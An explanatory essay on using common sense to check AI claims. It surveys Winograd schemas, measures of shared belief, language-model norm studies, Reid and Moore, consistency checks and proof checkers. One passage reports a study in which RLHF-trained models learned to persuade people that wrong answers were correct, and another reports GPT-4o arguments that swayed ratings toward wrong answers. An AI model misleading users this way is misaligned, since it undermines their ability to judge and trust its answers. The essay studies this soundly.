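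*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that the pairing makes the test hard to cheat. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. A program that always chooses the last noun will be right on one sentence and wrong on the other, so its expected score is 50%. The rules also exclude sentences with easy clues. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant doesn't qualify, since pills can't be pregnant.

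People get about 95% of the schemas right. At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58% on a set of similar problems. Researchers then fine-tuned pre-trained language models on sentences of this kind, and the best score reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. In 2011, the language researcher Ed Hovy had guessed that a smart graduate student could solve the test, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

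The success didn't show that the models had common sense. Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 standard sentences could be solved by word association. In one of them, a tree crashes through a roof, and the program must choose which needs repairing. Texts mention repairs to roofs far more often than repairs to trees, so the program can choose correctly without knowing anything about storms. When Elazar and colleagues corrected for such clues, for lax scoring and for knowledge leaked from training data, the scores dropped significantly. Models that picked the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation.

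The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned the test's makers in 2011 that people would devise clever tricks for one narrow kind of sentence. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of those makers, concluded that he was right. They also point out that some schemas work only in certain cultures. To solve one, the reader must see why Charlie should be grateful to Bob for paying for his college education. This schema would puzzle people in a country where college is nearly free.

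### How much do people share?

A test with an answer key assumes that everyone's common sense would give the same answers. Philosophers used to assume this too, but their reasoning was circular, because they defined common sense as what sensible people believe and sensible people as those who have common sense. Whiting and Watts (2024) avoided this circularity in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* by asking 2,046 people to rate 50 statements each, from a collection of 4,407 that included proverbs, campaign emails and entries in AI databases. For each statement, people said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would.

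*Consensus* measures how far opinion on a statement is from an even split. If a share *p* of people agree with it, then

*c* = 2 × |*p* − ½|

so consensus is 0 when opinion splits down the middle and 1 when it is unanimous. *Awareness*, *a*, is the share of people who correctly predict the majority view. A statement's *commonsensicality* is the geometric mean of the two:

*m* = √(*c* × *a*)

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) uses the statement that experience is imperative to run a country as an example. Of 22 people, 19 agreed, so *c* is 2 × (0.864 − 0.5), or 0.73. All but one expected most others to agree, so *a* is 0.95, and *m* is 0.83.

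Plain factual statements about the physical world scored highest, according to *Commonsensicality*, an account from the researchers' own lab, CSSLab. Whiting told Penn Today that age, education and politics made no significant difference to a person's score, but people who were good at inferring what others were thinking tended to score higher.

Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who share a whole set of beliefs. Liu (2024) reports in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of slides on the study, that only about 8% of people shared a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody shared half. These figures come from a sample of 50 claims, and a statistical model filled in missing answers. The model tended to overestimate agreement, so the true figures are probably lower.

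This sounds worse for common sense than it is. A quarter of 50 claims is about 12. Suppose 81% of people gave the popular answer to each of 12 claims, and their answers to different claims were unrelated. Then the share who gave the popular answer to all 12 would be

0.81¹² ≈ 0.08

or 8%. So few people may share a long list of beliefs even if a large majority holds each one. Someone who wants to check a single claim needs agreement only on the beliefs that bear on it, and on simple physical facts the agreement is often close to complete.

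### Do language models share it?

Nguyen and colleagues gave 35 language models the same statements and questions as the human participants and treated each model as one more person in the survey. A model's consensus score was the share of statements on which it sided with the human majority, and its awareness score was the share on which it correctly predicted that majority. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, had a combined score of 82.3% and outscored 64.5% of the people. But 25 of the 35 models were below the human median, and Claude 3 Opus outscored only about a third of people. An old model, Flan-T5-XXL, scored 80.4%, almost the same as GPT-4. Nearly all the models are long out of date.

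A low score on this measure isn't always a fault, because a system can reject a popular belief and still know that it is popular. For example, 12 of 21 people agreed with the saying that eighty percent of success is showing up. Claude 3 Opus lost marks for consensus because it disagreed, even though it correctly predicted that most people would agree.

The majority among a statement's raters sometimes differs by chance from the majority of all people. Each statement had about 23 raters. If 60% of all people agree with a statement, a random group of 23 will still have a majority against it about one time in six. A model that sided with the true majority would then lose marks.

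In a second test, Nguyen and colleagues treated a model's probability of answering yes as the share of an imaginary population that would say yes. They calculated each statement's commonsensicality score in that population and compared it with the score from real people. Scores from two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. The best model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43, GPT-3.5's at 0.33, and the newer GPT-4o's at only 0.13. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, so their imaginary populations were nearly unanimous where real people were split. Such a model may correctly predict the majority opinion but not how many people disagree.

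Newer studies find that models are much more accurate about everyday norms in some societies than in others. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, in ten situations each. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average ratings. An earlier study had found that models estimate American norms more accurately than most Americans in the sample did. In the 2026 study, however, the models' estimates differed between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the real ratings did.

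The models also had trouble telling which societies were stricter. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averaged between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about differences in what counts as vulgar. Asking in the local language helped a little. But people in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and no model reproduced the difference in either English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their answers for the United States.

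*Global PIQA* (2025) aims to test everyday knowledge more widely. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote its questions by hand in 141 language varieties. In one part of the test, more than half the questions refer to local foods, customs or traditions. The researchers conclude that models still need to improve on everyday knowledge in many languages.

Models still get some trick questions wrong, even in English. *BrainBench* (2026) has 100 questions that look trivial, some about plans that defeat their own purpose, such as walking to the car wash to save petrol. Eight models from the Claude and GPT families all got ten of the questions right in every run, but every model got three others wrong every time. *BrainBench* did not test the questions on a controlled sample of people, and people also make mistakes on easy questions, as the human raters did on Humanity's First Exam.

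People and models may make the same mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports an experiment with short problems about everyday causes, in which changing one word reversed the right answer. The change misled people and models in similar ways. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and question format, the answers of a small model, Gemma 4 12B, matched individual people's answers about as closely as people's answers matched each other. This similarity makes the models' mistakes harder to catch, because a reviewer who makes the same mistake will miss it.

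### The case for common sense as a judge

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid defended common sense against David Hume, who had argued from premises many philosophers accepted that we have no good grounds for believing in a world outside our own minds. Reid replied that our senses and our reason come from the same source, so someone who distrusts her eyes because of an argument has no better reason to trust the argument. He thought a day labourer could judge such basic beliefs as well as a philosopher. He also thought we could recognise these beliefs because people of every nation hold them, they appear too early in life to come from teaching, and nobody can do without them in practice.

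The English philosopher G. E. Moore defended common sense in 1925. He listed truisms that he claimed to know with certainty, including that he had a body and that the Earth had existed for many years before he was born. When a philosopher offered an argument against such a truism, Moore asked which was more certain, the truism or the argument's premises.

His question has a simple logic behind it. In a valid argument, the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. So the premises can't be more likely to be true together than the conclusion is:

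*P*(all premises) ≤ *P*(conclusion)

Suppose a man is 99.99% sure that he has hands, and someone presents a valid argument that he has none. To be consistent, he can give at most a 0.01% chance that all its premises are true. He can therefore reject the argument before finding out which premise is wrong.

People can tell that an argument is wrong without finding the mistake in it. An old schoolroom trick seems to prove that 1 equals 2 by hiding a division by zero. A pupil who can't find the bad step still knows there is one. Likewise, a shopkeeper can reject an AI system's long, fluent calculation if it ends with a refund larger than the price the customer paid.

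People have been sure of false things, which is an objection to using common sense as a check. For most of history, nearly everyone was sure that the Earth stood still. But people gave up that belief and went on living much as before, whereas nobody has managed to live without believing in other people or in the past. Science also relies on some common-sense beliefs when it corrects others, since an astronomer who shows that the Earth moves has to trust her eyes, her memory and her notes.

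This defence works only for a short list of beliefs. James Beattie, a follower of Reid, counted among his self-evident truths both his own existence and the principle that ingratitude deserves blame and punishment. Many people doubt that ungrateful people should be punished, and they can still cross the road safely. Most of what an AI system tells its users is even further from Moore's truisms than Beattie's principle is.

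### The case against

Many true claims sound wrong to common sense. In a cold kitchen, a metal spoon feels colder than the wooden board it is lying on because metal draws heat out of the hand faster, even though both are at the same temperature. A person who relied on touch would reject a system's statement that the two are equally cold, but a thermometer would show that the statement was correct.

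Some false beliefs are also widespread, such as the belief that people use only a tenth of their brains. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that people are more likely than language models to believe such myths. On these topics, a panel of ordinary people would often mark a system's correct answers as wrong.

Judgments about manners and morals depend on who is on the panel. A system that calls some behaviour on a bus acceptable may be right about one of the 90 societies in the survey of norms and wrong about another. People who live in a society can still check the system's claim about it, but they do so using local knowledge.

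A system may also persuade people that its wrong answers are right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) examines models trained with reinforcement learning to win human approval. The training made the models better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. When people had a few minutes to check each answer, the rate at which they approved wrong ones rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

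Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) found in *Arguments that Alter Minds* that people don't hold firm even on everyday questions, which are easier than those tasks. The researchers took 100 questions from two tests of common sense, one about social situations and one about general knowledge, and kept the right answer and one wrong answer for each. GPT-4o then wrote one argument for and one against each answer. One question asks where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer is the bedroom, and GPT-4o argued against it by pointing out that many people share a bedroom.

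Five people rated each answer in each condition, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The average ratings were:

| What people saw | Social: right answer | Social: wrong answer | General: right answer | General: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| Argument for the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Argument against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
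| Both arguments | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

An argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point, and an argument against a right answer lowered that answer's rating by more than a point. On the social questions, a wrong answer with an argument for it got 2.81, slightly more than the 2.72 for a right answer with an argument against it. So a system that consistently argued for the wrong side could eliminate people's preference for the right answer. Even an argument for a right answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that people became suspicious when someone bothered to defend the obvious.

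Some of these changes are reasonable, since a shared bedroom isn't private. But the arguments contained no new facts about the person with the radio, only circumstances that might apply. In the table, people who saw both arguments still preferred the right answer by about 1 point on the social questions and 1.5 on the general ones, compared with 1.8 and 1.9 when they saw neither. It therefore helps to ask for the other side, and it should help more to write down one's own judgement before reading the system's reasons.

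### Checking one claim

Common sense is quick and easy to apply, so it makes sense to use it first and turn to other checks only for claims it can't settle. Suppose a bakery asks a system to plan its delivery round. The system replies that the shortest loop through all 14 villages is 96 kilometres long, and that a driver who leaves at nine can be back by noon.

The driver knows nothing about route planning, but she knows that each delivery takes about ten minutes. Fourteen deliveries take 140 minutes, which leaves her 40 minutes to drive 96 kilometres. She would have to average 144 kilometres an hour on village roads, so she won't be back by noon. At a more realistic 48 kilometres an hour, she would be back at twenty past one. Reid described the same method of supposing that a statement is true, tracing its consequences and checking whether any are absurd.

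She can't see anything absurd in the claim that 96 kilometres is the shortest distance. But she can test whether the system's answers are consistent, even if she has never seen a map of the area. The shortest loop has the same length wherever it starts, so if she lists the villages in a different order and the system finds a loop of 91 kilometres, 96 was not the shortest. She can also take one village off the list. The shortest loop through the remaining 13 can't be longer than the shortest loop through all 14, since the van could follow the old route and drive past the extra village. If the system now answers 99 kilometres, she has found a mistake.

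Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used checks like these in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), on tasks where nobody could say for certain which answers were right. They found that a chess engine gave conflicting evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that some sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to his record. A reader can see that something went wrong in each case without any skill at chess or law.

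Consistency checks can show that a system is wrong, but they can't show that it is right. A system that returned the same poor route every time would pass the test with the reordered list. The system's own confidence doesn't help much either, since systems are often confident in false answers. The rest of the bakery's plan has to go elsewhere:

- Whether the loaded van may cross the old bridge on the route is a question for the county's engineer.
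- Whether the traffic allows 48 kilometres an hour is a question for an experiment. The driver can time the round on a few mornings.
- Whether any shorter loop exists is a question for mathematics. There are 14!/2, or about 43.6 billion, possible loops, and a person who compared one every second would need about 1,400 years. A program can rule them out in large groups and write down a proof that none is shorter than 96 kilometres, which a second program can then check.

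However, the proof would apply only to the table of distances that the bakery supplied, not to the roads themselves. If the table includes a road that closed last year, the van will get stuck even though the proof is valid. The driver, who knows the roads, is the most likely to spot the mistake.

### A claim for a proof checker

Some claims have no consequences that ordinary people can judge. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades.

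When a globe turns, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an *invariant subspace*, a part of the space that the operation maps into itself. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every linear operation maps at least one line into itself, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions.

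The standard example of such a space is ℓ², whose points are infinite lists of numbers whose squares add up to a finite total. One operation on ℓ² moves every number one place to the right and puts a 0 in front. It keeps no line in place, but a list that starts with 0 still starts with 0 afterwards, so these lists form an invariant subspace. The question was whether every bounded linear operation, meaning one that never stretches a list by more than some fixed factor, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero list and the whole space. A subspace is closed if it contains every point that its points approach.

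Expert intuition was not a reliable guide here. The Conversation's *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?* describes a 13-page paper from 2023 in which Per Enflo, who had already solved two other famous problems in the field, argued that the answer was yes. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operation with no such subspace. Applying this operation repeatedly to any list except the zero list gives results whose combinations come as close as one likes to every list in ℓ². Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the construction, which joins larger and larger finite spaces. The operations on these spaces give zero after enough repetitions, and small adjustments make it possible to pass to a limit on ℓ².

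People don't encounter infinite lists in everyday life, so the driver's method doesn't help here. If anything, the globe would lead most people to guess the wrong answer. No experiment could settle the question either. But the proof is only five pages long, and a computer has verified it, according to Antipov (2026) in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*.

A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps or stated axioms. A person or an AI system has to write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, which leaves no gaps for the reader to fill in. Fluent writing doesn't affect the result, so the checker is immune to the arguments that swayed the people in Palta and colleagues' study. Fatigue doesn't affect it either, however long the proof. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis,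 a famous statement about prime numbers, in November 2026, the proof took up 17 million lines of Lean.

Some mathematical claims need less machinery to check. In July 2026, Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerned certain formulas that map a space to itself. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that the announcement was 216 characters long. The counterexample is a single map of three-dimensional space, so a student with algebra software can test it. She can calculate the quantity that the conjecture requires to be constant, then show that the map sends two different points to the same point, which proves that it has no inverse.

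People still have to check that the formal statement matches the question, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes. If the code for the invariant subspace problem left out the word "bounded", the checker might accept a valid proof about a different and perhaps much easier question. The driver would notice if the bakery proof concerned a route that never returned to the bakery, but only a specialist would notice the missing word in the statement about ℓ².

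Proof-checking software can also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let a very short invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pass as valid. The theorem is true, but its real proof is far longer. The usual protection is a second checker written by different programmers, since both would need the same flaw to accept the same bad proof. Anthropic (2026) reports that its Lean proof of the theorem, about 13 million lines long, relies on only three standard axioms and passed two independent outside checkers.

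Checking a proof also doesn't make people understand it. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026) that the computer is "extraordinarily picky, way pickier than I am", but that he didn't yet understand why the Riemann proof works and expected to have to study it himself.

### What a clash shows

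When a system's claim clashes with common sense, the importance of the clash depends on how often people reject true claims of that kind. Suppose that 5% of a system's claims are false, whatever the subject. The chance that a claim is false, given that people reject it, is the share of all claims that are false and rejected, divided by the share that are rejected. With invented but plausible rates, the results are:

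| Kind of claim | People reject this share of false claims | People reject this share of true claims | Chance that a rejected claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's truisms | 90% | 0.1% | 98% |
| Everyday matters | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| Specialist subjects | 60% | 50% | 6% |

If a system tells a man that he has no body, common sense is enough to reject the claim. A clash with common sense makes an everyday claim about six times as likely to be false, but the claim is still more likely to be true. On a specialist subject, a clash raises the chance that the claim is false only from 5% to 6%, so the user learns almost nothing from it. The user learns equally little from agreement, since people would also have accepted 40% of the false claims.

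Outside Moore's short list, then, a clash is a reason to look again at the claim and isn't a verdict on it. Looking again sometimes shows that the system was right. Many people refuse to believe that in a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. Someone who traces the consequences will find that 23 people make 253 pairs, and that each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of a match. The chance that no pair matches is roughly

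(364/365)²⁵³ ≈ 0.50

and an exact calculation puts it at 49.3%. The doubters are usually thinking of the chance that somebody in the group shares their own birthday, which is only about 6%.
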